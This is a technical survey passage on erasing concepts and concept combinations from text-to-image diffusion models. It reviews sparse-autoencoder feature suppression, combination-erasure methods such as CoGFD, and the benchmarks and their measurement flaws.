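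Zarei and colleagues did not report a random control, but their 28 runs of six blocks could have provided something close to one. The best run lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, and the six blocks with the highest attention scores lowered it by 0.070. They report only the best run, not the average over all 28, which would have shown how much six blocks typically lower the score.

A random control would be easy to pass, since deleting 0.1% of a large network at random probably changes very little. A stricter control deletes weights that are just as large and active but belong to a different concept, and the tests on retained classes in effect do this. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, deleting the weights that promote a class lowered recognition of that class by 76 points and of the others by 7. For ConceptPrune, the drops were 65 and 12 points. The chosen weights therefore matter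 far more to their own class than to the rest, which is good evidence for selective dependence, at least among ten dissimilar objects and with short prompts.

The evidence that localisation improves retraining is weaker. Zarei and colleagues compared retraining five chosen blocks with retraining the whole model, so the smaller effect on neighbouring styles could come from the choice of blocks or from changing fewer weights. Retraining five random blocks would distinguish between these explanations.

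## Experiments that suppress sparse autoencoder features

Pruning can damage neighbouring concepts because one neuron often helps represent several of them. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons. The layers in the following experiments describe each patch of a picture with 1,280 numbers, yet a patch could show any of thousands of objects, textures and colours. The network can represent them all if each concept is a pattern across many neurons, which corresponds to a direction in a 1,280-dimensional space. When there are more directions than neurons, the directions overlap and each neuron takes part in several. This does little harm as long as any one patch contains only a few concepts.

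A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity of a patch as a short list of learned directions, called features, with a strength for each. Most of the studies below use this design:

$$z=\operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder, on the left, takes the activity $x$ of one patch and computes a strength for each of 20,480 features. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest, usually 32. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its strength and adds the results to get $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

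$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, which has a small weight $\alpha$, trains features that have stopped activating so that they come back into use. Neither term refers to any concept. Researchers hope that if each patch must be described with only 32 features, the most efficient features will correspond to recognisable things.

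In an invented layer with two neurons, a cat drawn as a sketch produces the activity (5.1, 4.2). The encoder gives the features "cat", "sketch" and "grass" strengths of 5, 2 and 0.3, and TopK with $k=2$ drops "grass". The direction for "cat" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "sketch" is (1, 0). If we ignore the offsets, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4). The autoencoder fails to reconstruct the remaining (0.1, 0.2), which the program adds back after the edit.

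| Operation | Resulting activity |
|---|---|
| No edit | (5.1, 4.2) |
| Set "cat" to zero | (2.1, 0.2) |
| Multiply "cat" by −1 | (−0.9, −3.8) |
| Multiply "cat" by −20 | (−57.9, −79.8) |
| Switch off the first neuron instead | (0, 4.2) |

Setting the feature to zero removes the cat and keeps the sketch. The first neuron encodes all of "sketch" but only part of "cat", so switching it off removes the sketch and leaves part of the cat. Multiplying the feature by −20 makes the activity about fifteen times as large as before.

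### How SAeUron finds and suppresses features

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested it on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects in 50 styles. The benchmark comes with a fine-tuned copy of the model and with classifiers to score the images.

Cywiński and Deja chose where to read the activity by bypassing the cross-attention blocks one at a time and comparing the pictures. Bypassing one block in the second half of the U-Net did the most damage to objects, and bypassing the next block removed almost all of the style. These blocks also contain self-attention and feed-forward layers, so the test doesn't show which kind of layer matters. They trained a separate autoencoder on each of the two blocks' outputs, using 81,600 prompts and all fifty denoising steps. The prompts differ from those in the benchmark's test but cover the same objects and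 styles. The autoencoders left 18% and 20% of the variation in the activity unexplained.

Next, they scored every feature for the target concept $c$ at each denoising step:

$$s_i=\frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)}-\frac{\mu_i(D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{\neg c})}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$, $D_c$ is activity from prompts that name the concept, and $D_{\neg c}$ is activity from prompts that don't. The score is the feature's share of activity when the concept is present, minus its share when the concept is absent. A feature with 4% of the activity for cat prompts and 0.5% for the others would score 0.035. Nearly all features score close to zero. The method selects one feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object.

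During generation, the autoencoder sits between the chosen block and the next one. Wherever a selected feature is stronger than its average over all prompts, the program replaces its strength $z_i$ with $\gamma_c\,\mu_i(D_c)\,z_i$, where $\gamma_c$ is a negative number. It then decodes the result, adds back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and passes the sum to the next block. For styles, $\gamma_c=-1$ was enough. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned $\gamma_c$ separately for each object and chose values from −1 to −30.

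After a style was removed, the classifier recognised it in 3.2% of images, other styles in 98.7%, and the objects in 98.1%. Objects were harder to remove, and the classifier still recognised the erased object in 15.8% of images and other objects in 90.1%. It recognised the requested style in only 76.8%, so removing an object often also disturbed the style.

Two further experiments tested whether the selected features correspond to the concepts. Strengthening a style's features while the model generated from an empty prompt produced pictures in that style, although the evidence consists of example images. A simple classifier could identify the object from the strengths of the selected features alone. It did worse with randomly chosen features but still far better than guessing, so information about an object extends beyond the one or two features the method suppresses.

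The autoencoder must also be trained on the concept being erased. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles, the classifier recognised erased styles in 0.2% of images when those styles were in the training set, compared with 49% when they were not.

### Training features to match concepts

An unsupervised autoencoder can spread one concept over several features, a problem known as feature splitting. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by assigning one feature to each concept. They started with a trained autoencoder, picked the highest-scoring feature for each object and style, and continued training with extra loss terms. The main one is $-\log\sigma(v_c)$, where $v_c$ is the assigned feature's strength before TopK and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This term is small only if the feature is strongly active when the concept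 is present. Another term penalises correlation between object features and style features.

For "flowers", the top feature's score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404. Since each concept now has a single feature, only the multiplier needs tuning, which takes 7 trials instead of 210. The average multiplier for objects shrank in magnitude, from −21.25 to −6.60. When the researchers removed nine objects in succession, unlearning accuracy was 92.4% (64% for SAeUron), but accuracy on everything else fell to 60.9% (48.4% for SAeUron). Similar concepts still interfere with each other. Cats and dogs shared a most active feature at ten denoising steps, the same number as in SAeUron.

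Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, let each concept keep several features but trained different concepts to use different ones. Their method, SAEParate, averages the feature strengths over a picture, giving more weight to positions that attend to the concept's word, and scales the result to length 1 to get a vector $u$. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ of the same concept, it adds the loss

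$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

The sum runs over all other pictures in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant of 0.07. The loss falls when the two pictures use similar features and rises when picture $i$ resembles pictures of other concepts. SAEParate also adds a hidden layer to the encoder. In a smaller training run, the average object score was 84.1% with neither change, 90.2% with the new loss alone, 80.6% with the hidden layer alone, and 95.2% with both. Reconstruction became somewhat worse, with unexplained variation rising from 17% to 22%.

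The separation helps most with closely related concepts, which pruning handled badly. After removing golden retrievers, SAEParate kept 77.2% accuracy on 13 other dog breeds, against 33.1% for SAeUron. When Kim and colleagues removed five objects in succession, SAeUron's accuracy on other concepts fell from 97.9% after the first removal to 5.0% after the fifth, while SAEParate's fell from 97.1% to 87.7%. SAEParate's suppression was uneven, however. After the fifth removal, the classifier still recognised butterflies in a third of the images meant to omit them.

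The table gives results for object removal on UnlearnCanvas. SalUn, which retrains the weights, is there for comparison.

| Method and source of the figures | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised | Style recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn, benchmark figures | 13.1% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja | 15.8% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| SAeUron, rerun in the SAEmnesia paper | 12.8% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
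| SAeUron, published figures quoted by Kim and colleagues | 21.2% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 5.4% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| SAEParate | 4.8% | 95.9% | 94.3% |

The four rows for SAEmnesia, SAEParate and the two later sets of SAeUron figures show how much the size of an improvement depends on the baseline. Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia's average over the three measures (counting non-recognition of the erased object as success) is 9.2 points higher than SAeUron's, but the gain would be about 1.6 points against the SAeUron figures that Kim and colleagues quote. The evidence for SAEParate's lead over SAeUron is stronger, because Kim and colleagues also retrained SAeUron for as many epochs as SAEParate. The retrained SAeUron averaged 88.6%, compared with 95.1% for SAEParate.

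Results on newer models are much weaker. On SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four denoising steps, SAEmnesia left the target recognisable in 36% of images and cut recognition of other objects to 45%. SAEParate's corresponding figures on a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 were 28% and 60%. The classifiers were trained on UnlearnCanvas images, so they may have caused some of these errors.

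### Detecting a concept versus editing it

All these scores count an object as erased when the classifier names something else, so a picture with a grey blob in place of a horse would pass. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, checked how often this happens, including with their own method, SAEmnesia. They used a vision-language model to look for blobs, blank areas and ghostly shapes, which it found in 57% of SAeUron's images and 49.8% of SAEmnesia's, compared with 2% for the unedited model. For birds, SAeUron's rate was 98%.

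These rates may be too low. On a subset of 150 images, the majority of 18 human raters found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the vision-language model flagged 39.5%. The raters found no artefacts in the unedited model's pictures, but the vision-language model flagged 10% of them.

The invented example above suggests the cause. A large negative multiplier not only removes a feature but also pushes the activity far in the opposite direction, to values the later layers were not trained on. Cassano and colleagues found that with SAeUron's median multiplier, 27.6% of individual values fell outside the original distribution, and about half of the patches had an overall activity size outside the normal range. Weaker multipliers caused less damage but left parts of the object in place.

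They therefore stopped editing the features and used them only as detectors. Their alternative, patch replacement, marks every patch where a concept's feature exceeds its average, along with the patches next to it. It then replaces the activity in each marked patch with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same picture, so all the activity still comes from the model's own computation.

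| Autoencoder | Artefacts, editing features | Artefacts, replacing patches | Erased object recognised, editing | Erased object recognised, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 5.4% | 8.6% |

In direct comparisons, human raters who expressed a preference chose patch replacement over SAEmnesia 95.5% of the time. Raters judged both pictures bad in a fifth of all judgements.

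This is strong evidence that large negative multipliers damage images. The argument's other claim, that features detect concepts well, needs more qualification. When SAeUron's features were used without the margin of neighbouring patches, the classifier still recognised the object in 51% of images, so the features miss much of what has to be removed. Artefacts barely decreased for dogs (from 56.9% to 52.9%) and did not decrease for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to uneven detection. On SDXL-Turbo, patch replacement cut artefacts from 61% to 8%, but the classifier recognised the supposedly erased object in about 86% of images with either method.

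The dispute also affects what these experiments can show about where a concept is located. Multiplying a feature by −20 does more than switch it off, and the object may disappear because the edit disrupts everything in that patch. Multiplying by zero would test directly whether the feature produces the object, but the multipliers that SAeUron and SAEmnesia tried start at −1, which excludes zero. Patch replacement doesn't test this either, because it overwrites all 1,280 numbers at a position. It shows only that the feature marks the object's location.

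Kim and colleagues respond briefly that patch replacement addresses how to intervene, whereas SAEParate improves the choice of features to intervene on. Their settings lend this some support, since SAEParate used a multiplier of −0.1 for every style and about half of the objects, which may be close to switching the feature off. The comparison with SAeUron's −30 is only rough, because the edit also multiplies by the feature's average strength, which differs between autoencoders. Kim and colleagues report FID but no artefact rate, so it is still unknown whether better-separated features avoid the damage. The two approaches could be combined by using SAEParate's features to choose which patches to replace.

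### Who can remove the edit

SAeUron, SAEmnesia, SAEParate and patch replacement all act during generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. Cassano and colleagues present this as an advantage of *SAEmnesia*, since detaching the autoencoder restores the original model exactly. A company that runs the model on its own servers can therefore correct an edit easily, and users who can only send prompts cannot undo it. But as Kumar and colleagues objected, anyone who has the weights can leave the autoencoder out, so the edit offers no durability against them.

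When *PEAK* appeared in August 2026, it described converting sparse features into a permanent edit as largely unexplored. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried one way of doing it in *Concept Acupuncturist*. They used four existing autoencoders, each trained on a different block of SDXL-Turbo, and scored every feature with nearly the same formula as SAeUron. Their method targets the block that contains the highest-scoring feature. In that block, it selects all features that score at least a fifth as high as the best one and suppresses each in proportion to its score. Suppressing any one of the five most active features for "church" failed to remove the church, which suggests that several features can matter.

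The autoencoder then serves only to prepare training data. For prompts that name the concept, the researchers record the block's input and compute what its output would be after the features are suppressed. For other prompts, they record the normal output. They train the block to reproduce both sets of outputs and then discard the autoencoder. Because the recorded inputs are enough, training doesn't have to repeat the denoising process, which cuts the time per training step by 46%. Generation also runs at full speed, whereas Xiahou and colleagues found that SAeUron slowed SDXL-Turbo by 73%. (On Stable Diffusion 1.5, estimates of SAeUron's slowdown range from 2% to 10%.)

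In one-step generation, the method successfully removed concepts 36 percentage points more often than the best competing method, averaged over four concepts. Part of this margin probably reflects weak competition, since the researchers also found that methods designed for older versions of Stable Diffusion, such as ESD, are much less effective on SDXL-Turbo. The objection about artefacts also partly applies, because the training targets come from features multiplied by a negative number, and Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that strong suppression can distort the picture. A block that learns these targets accurately could learn the distortion too.

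Removing Concept Acupuncturist's edit requires changing the model's weights, as fine-tuning does. The paper's threat model covers people who detach added modules or write evasive prompts, but excludes responsibility for later changes to the weights.

If an edit stays outside the weights, a user might leave the autoencoder attached and train a LoRA for an unrelated style on the model underneath. The features, their average strengths and the chosen multipliers all come from the original model's activity, and the new training could shift that activity until the edit no longer matches it. The papers on SAeUron, SAEmnesia, SAEParate and patch replacement don't report testing this. Xiahou and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on Stable Diffusion XL also work on SDXL-Turbo, which developers made from it by extensive further training. Similarly, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026)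 uses autoencoders trained on an original model to examine edited versions of it. Features can therefore remain readable after the weights change, but suppressing them may no longer remove the concept. Researchers could test this by measuring the detection rate before and after training a LoRA, with the autoencoder attached both times.

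## Experiments that suppress a combination and keep its parts

The edits described so far suppress a concept wherever it appears, but a model's owner sometimes wants to suppress only a combination of concepts. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "A mouse in Disney Style", for which Stable Diffusion draws something close to Mickey Mouse. Removing either mice or the style would prevent that picture, but also many harmless ones. A combination edit should stop the model from drawing the two together but still let it draw each one alone or with something else.

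Given "cat" and "sketch", methods that remove several concepts at once, such as MACE and *Forget-It-All*, are designed to remove every cat and every sketch. A combination edit should instead change only sketches of cats and leave photographs of cats and sketches of dogs unchanged.

Suppressing one combination doesn't suppress its theme, because many other combinations can express it. "Kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer" both depict underage drinking, although they share only the verb. Nie and colleagues also point out that even if a model no longer draws Superman by name, it may still assemble him from a man, blue tights and a red cape.

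### How often models draw unwanted combinations

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, built a benchmark called TwoHamsters. It contains 20,073 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts in six categories of harm. Each concept is acceptable alone, but the pair suggests something objectionable, as a car and a wine bottle suggest drink-driving. The researchers tested ten text-to-image models and three systems that also accept pictures as input.

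A classifier checks whether each image contains both parts and, separately, whether it has the objectionable meaning. This distinguishes models that avoid the meaning from models that merely fail to draw what the prompt describes.

| Model | Images with both parts | Share of those with the objectionable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 48.0% | 86.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 76.8% | 93.2% |
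| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 99.1% |

Older models look safer mainly because they often leave out one of the parts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that as models follow prompts more faithfully, they also produce more unwanted combinations. The figures for FLUX.1 are high partly because the researchers used that model's images to decide which prompts to keep, but the trend is clear without FLUX.1.

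The safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion caught none of these images. Zhang and colleagues trained another detector on half of the benchmark. It caught 90.6% of the objectionable images when the same pairs appeared in training and testing, but 68.3% when the test pairs were new.

The classifier is less reliable at rating meaning than at recognising the parts. Its ratings correlated well with those of human experts on the benchmark's own pairs (0.83) but only moderately on combinations from another dataset (0.49).

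### How CoGFD separates a combination from its parts

Nie and colleagues were the first to treat combinations as a separate problem. They define a combination $m$ as a conjunction of concepts,

$$m=c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\dots\wedge c_k$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The aim is to make images of a theme much rarer while leaving the model's ability to draw other themes nearly unchanged. A conjunction doesn't specify how its parts relate. Nie and colleagues partly get around this by listing actions as parts, so that "kids drink wine" becomes kids, drink and wine. Even so, "a cat chasing a dog" and "a dog chasing a cat" would have the same list.

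The CoGFD method first uses GPT-4 to write a graph of related concepts. One copy of GPT-4, the Generator, splits the combination into its parts and lists equivalent wordings and narrower cases. A second copy, the Reviewer, checks the result and requests corrections. In one graph, the Generator listed "youth drinks beverage" as a case of "kids drink wine", and the Reviewer had it changed to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". The program then picks one of the new combinations and repeats the process.

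The graph supplies the training prompts. For any prompt $p$, let

$$D(p)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{early steps}}\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,p,t)\big\rVert$$

be the total difference between the noise predictions of the model in training and those of the original model. CoGFD minimises

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\,D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)},\qquad \alpha=0.1$$

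The first term shrinks as the prediction for the combination moves away from the original, and the second grows as the predictions for the parts move. Before training, every $D$ is zero and the loss is 1. If the combination moves by 3 units and the parts by 0.05 in total, the loss falls to 0.95. If the parts move by 0.5 instead, it rises to 1.49. The first term cannot lower the loss by more than 0.1, so once the parts have moved by more than about 0.105, the loss exceeds its starting value however far the combination has moved. The loss therefore protects the parts strictly, at least when a prompt names them alone.

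ESD and *Ablating Concepts* train the model towards a specific prediction, whereas this loss only requires the prediction for the combination to differ from the original. A prompt for the combination could therefore produce a photograph of a cat, an unrelated scene or a damaged picture.

Nie and colleagues tested what the graph contributes by removing one type of relation at a time. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.5 to suppress object-style pairs from UnlearnCanvas and measured CLIP scores.

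| Graph | CLIP score, combination (lower is better) | CLIP score, parts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| Full graph | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| Without the split into parts | 20.77 | 25.02 |
| Without equivalent wordings | 27.72 | 28.10 |
| Without narrower cases | 24.61 | 27.91 |

Without the split, the loss has no parts to preserve, and the score for the parts drops by 6.4 points instead of 1.7. Removing the equivalent wordings cuts the suppression by about half.

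### The earliest denoising steps matter most

CoGFD compares predictions only at early denoising steps. Stable Diffusion numbers its steps from 1,000 (pure noise) down to 0 (a finished latent), and Nie and colleagues tried different parts of this range.

| Steps used in the edit | CLIP score, combination | CLIP score, parts |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
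| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750–1000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990–1000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Editing steps 750 to 1000 cut the combination's score from 33.1 to 22.4 but the parts' score only from 31.4 to 29.8. Editing only the ten noisiest steps had almost the same effect. Nie and colleagues explain that the model forms high-level features, such as structure, in the early steps and adds fine detail later, so the early steps determine whether the features of both parts occur together.

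*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this explanation. It decoded Stable Diffusion 2.1's estimates of the final image during generation. Birds and bodies were recognisable in the first steps, but Van Gogh's style appeared only later. This makes the result of Nie and colleagues harder to interpret, because their combinations paired an object with a style. If the style forms late, an edit to the earliest steps may break the combination mainly by disturbing the object.

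### Which part went missing

CLIP scores can't settle that question. A score of 22.4 for "a sketch of a cat" means that the picture matches the prompt poorly, but it might be a photograph of a cat, a sketch of something else or a smear. Nie and colleagues also tracked the scores for the combination and its parts during training. The two had a correlation of 0.82, the lowest of the five methods they compared but still high. The parts still lost quality as the combination disappeared, but more slowly.

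CLIP also has trouble telling which concepts belong together. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that it recognises individual concepts but behaves like a "bag of concepts" when it matches images to text, which is how a CLIP score is computed. A picture of a white dog and a red cat may therefore score nearly as well for "a red dog and a white cat" as a correct picture would. Ablation can cause such mix-ups. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes how removing the car from "a blue car next to a dog" can produce a blue dog. A classifier that only detects dogs would count this as a success.

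Separate classifiers for objects and styles are more informative, and Nie and colleagues used them in a second experiment. They combined ten objects with ten styles to make 100 pairs, and edited the model to suppress each pair until the classifiers recognised neither the object nor the style in images for that pair. Then they tested the other pairs. Forget-Me-Not, one of the methods compared, reduces attention to the target concept.

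| Method | Object recognised: target object, other styles | Object recognised: other objects and styles | Style recognised: target style, other objects | Style recognised: other objects and styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| CoGFD | 93.7% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 91.4% | 42.8% | 89.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 90.1% | 89.7% | 96.1% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 89.5% | 73.1% | 85.7% |
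| ESD | 47.5% | 80.2% | 41.1% | 83.0% |

SalUn suppressed "a sketch of a cat" largely by damaging the sketch style, Forget-Me-Not did more damage to the cat, and ESD damaged both. CoGFD provides the best evidence that an edit can suppress a combination and keep its parts. After its edit, the model drew the target object about as reliably as any other object, and the target style lost about five points compared with other styles.

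Training continued until neither part was recognisable, which limits what the experiment can show. When the prompt asks for a sketch of a cat, the edited model draws neither a cat nor a sketch. An owner who wants to block the picture may not mind, but a user might reasonably expect a photograph of a cat. As in the sparse autoencoder experiments, a damaged picture would also count as a successful edit.

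### One combination edited, 99 others tested

To test whether suppression extends to a whole theme, Nie and colleagues built HarmfulCmb, a set of ten themes with 100 combinations each. GPT-4 wrote the combinations, and people kept those for which Stable Diffusion drew the theme. For each theme, the researchers edited the model to suppress one combination and generated 495 images from the other 99, using five random seeds for each. Human raters counted how many images matched the theme. In every theme, CoGFD left fewer matching images than any of the five other methods.

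The comparison favours CoGFD in two ways. The other methods worked from a single combination, while CoGFD also trained on the related ones in its graph. Giving every method the same list would show how much of CoGFD's advantage comes from its loss and how much from GPT-4's list. GPT-4 also wrote the test combinations, so they may resemble the ones in the graph more closely than real users' prompts would. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset covers a narrow range of themes, mostly involving minors.

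### Results from another laboratory

Zhang and colleagues tested CoGFD and eight other methods on Stable Diffusion XL, using the ten TwoHamsters pairs with the most prompts. KSCU, one of the eight, concentrates its training on key denoising steps.

| Method | Both parts drawn, target pair | Share of those with the objectionable meaning | Both parts drawn, harmless pairs | Single parts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
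| No edit | 81.3% | 93.8% | 89.8% | 95.9% |
| CoGFD | 69.6% | 88.2% | 89.6% | 95.4% |
| ESD | 66.9% | 85.1% | 88.6% | 93.3% |
| KSCU | 61.0% | 86.9% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

CoGFD again preserved the parts well, but both parts of the target pair still appeared together in 70% of images. If a combination is defined as both parts appearing together, the edit failed in all of those images. The share of images that contained both parts and had the objectionable meaning fell from 77% to 62%. About three-quarters of this drop came from images that lacked one of the parts. Zhang and colleagues regard a missing part as a failure to follow the prompt, but leaving out a part is one way for a combination edit to succeed, provided the model can still draw that part for other prompts.

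The evidence on unrelated combinations is mixed. CoGFD hardly affected the harmless pairs, but on other TwoHamsters pairs the share of images showing both parts fell from 88.5% to 74.5%. Adding a system prompt, which does not change the weights, also lowered this share by ten percentage points, so the figure for the unedited model may not be fully comparable.

Zhang and colleagues ran every method with its default settings and note that most were designed for older versions of Stable Diffusion. Better settings might improve CoGFD's result, but its strong performance on version 1.5 did not carry over to XL without further tuning.

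### Two methods from 2026

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, tried to find the weights responsible for a combination and train only those. Their method, TRuST, generates an image from the combination's prompt and calculates how strongly each cross-attention weight affects the CLIP score between the image and the prompt. It selects weights whose effect is more than two standard deviations above average and repeats the selection after every training step, because the relevant weights change during the edit. For combinations, training makes the noise prediction less sensitive to the selected weights, while a second loss term protects other concepts.

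After TRuST suppressed one combination, the CLIP score for prompts for that combination was 19.3, compared with 31.3 for the unedited model, and the score for other prompts was 30.4. With four combinations, the two scores were 21.1 and 30.7. TRuST needed 60 training steps, compared with 150 for CoGFD. These CLIP results share the weakness of other CLIP measurements and are somewhat circular, because TRuST uses the CLIP score to select the weights and the same score measures the outcome. The main comparison with CoGFD also uses CLIP scores.

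Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, worked on the activity in the middle of the U-Net. Their method, DMU, suppresses an object in certain styles and keeps it in others. It averages the activity over all positions in the picture and scales the result to length 1, which gives a vector $f(x)$ for each training picture $x$. It also keeps a running average $\mu$ of this activity for the object in permitted styles, scaled in the same way. Training then adds

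$$\ell(x)=\begin{cases}-\,\mu\cdot f(x) & \text{if the object is in a permitted style}\\[2pt] +\,\mu\cdot f(x) & \text{if the object is in a forbidden style}\end{cases}$$

to the ordinary training loss on pictures that the model should still be able to draw. Minimising $\ell$ pulls permitted pictures towards the running average and pushes forbidden ones away from it.

In the main test on UnlearnCanvas, Xiao and colleagues suppressed one object in six styles at a time and averaged the results over objects. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier still recognised the object in 12.9% of images in the forbidden styles. It recognised the same object in 89.4% of images in permitted styles, and other objects in 85.6%. With Stable Diffusion XL, the figures were 0%, 98.1% and 89.8%. Without the term that pulls permitted images towards the average, recognition of the object in permitted styles fell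 to 38.2% on version 1.5. Suppressing some combinations without protecting the others therefore also removes much of the object from permitted styles.

DMU's measure of success also shows which part is missing, since it counts the images generated for a forbidden pair in which the classifier doesn't recognise the object. Xiao and colleagues don't report whether those images keep the style. Their comparison with other methods leaves out CoGFD, and two of the methods it includes have identical results on all four main measures, which looks like a copying error. The evidence that DMU works is therefore stronger than the evidence that it outperforms other methods.

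### Where the text encoder assembles a combination

The text encoder begins to combine a prompt's concepts before the U-Net receives them. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied this process in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Deep Floyd, which use different text encoders. They gave the image generator the output of the encoder's intermediate layers instead of its final output. The resulting pictures show what the generator can draw from each layer's output.

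In Deep Floyd, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects with different colours between layers 20 and 24. Early layers often produced the right concepts in the wrong relationship. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the last layer put the cake on the cloud.

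The experiment used a fairly small sample of prompts, 80 for the tests with colours, and the main analysis included only prompts that the complete model drew correctly. The results are also inherently ambiguous because developers train the generator on the encoder's final output. An earlier layer may therefore already contain the relationship in a form that the generator can't use.

Despite these limits, the result suggests that combinations depend on later processing than single objects do. It also helps explain what CoGFD changes. CoGFD trains only the cross-attention layers, so the text encoder still assembles "a sketch of a cat" as before, but the edited layers respond to it differently.

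### A two-by-two test for combination units

None of this shows whether a model has units that specifically produce a combination. If switching off a unit stops the model from drawing sketches of cats, the unit might produce cats, sketches or only the two together. To find out which, a researcher can test the four prompts that pair an animal (dog or cat) with a medium (photograph or sketch). The invented figures below give the share of images that contain everything the prompt requests.

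| Unit switched off | Photo of a dog (neither) | Photo of a cat (cat only) | Sketch of a dog (sketch only) | Sketch of a cat (both) | "Both" as predicted from the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 89% |
| A | 95% | 10% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| B | 95% | 94% | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| C | 95% | 93% | 88% | 12% | 86% |
| D | 60% | 55% | 50% | 30% | 46% |

The prediction in the last column is the "cat only" rate times the "sketch only" rate, divided by the "neither" rate. This assumes that changing the dog to a cat has the same proportional effect in a sketch as in a photograph. For unit A, the prediction is 10% × 89% ÷ 95%, or about 9%.

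Switching off unit A or unit B nearly eliminates sketches of cats, as predicted, because A helps to produce cats and B helps to produce sketches. Switching off C leaves both parts almost intact, yet sketches of cats appear in 12% of images instead of the predicted 86%, so C is a good candidate for a combination unit. Switching off D also produces fewer sketches of cats than predicted, but it damages photographs of dogs as well. General damage may affect difficult prompts first, and *Diffusion Lens* found that combinations need more processing. Testing another combination of similar difficulty, such as a watercolour of a horse, would help to rule out this explanation for C.

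Counting unit C's failed images by what they show can help explain the unit's role. If most are photographs of cats, the unit may help apply the sketch style to cats. If most contain neither a cat nor a sketch, switching the unit off may just disrupt the model's response to that prompt.

CoGFD's results with objects and styles match the pattern of unit C. The target pair disappeared, while recognition of its parts in other pairs stayed above 92%. This shows that the edit is specific to the combination, but it doesn't identify a unit, because the edit retrained the cross-attention layers as a whole.

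As of December 2026, no published study appears to have located units for a combination, switched them off and checked that the parts survive. TRuST comes closest, because it selects weights for a combination, but Mansi and colleagues report switching-off experiments only for single concepts. Switching off 23 "concept neurons" for Van Gogh removed his style but also damaged unrelated images, and switching off 14 for "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs. Mansi and colleagues also don't report how far the weights selected for a combination overlap with those for its parts. Such overlap seems likely, and *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that existing methods rest on the false assumption that concepts can be suppressed independently even when they share regions of activity.

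*DifFRACT* (2026) hints that such units might exist. In a late layer of a transformer generator, it found learned features that respond more to composition and context than to individual objects. One was active along the right-hand edge of the main object, and another responded to tiled walls and bathroom interiors. A bathroom feature could represent a combination of tiles, sink and bath, or "bathroom" as a single concept. The two-by-two test could help distinguish the two.

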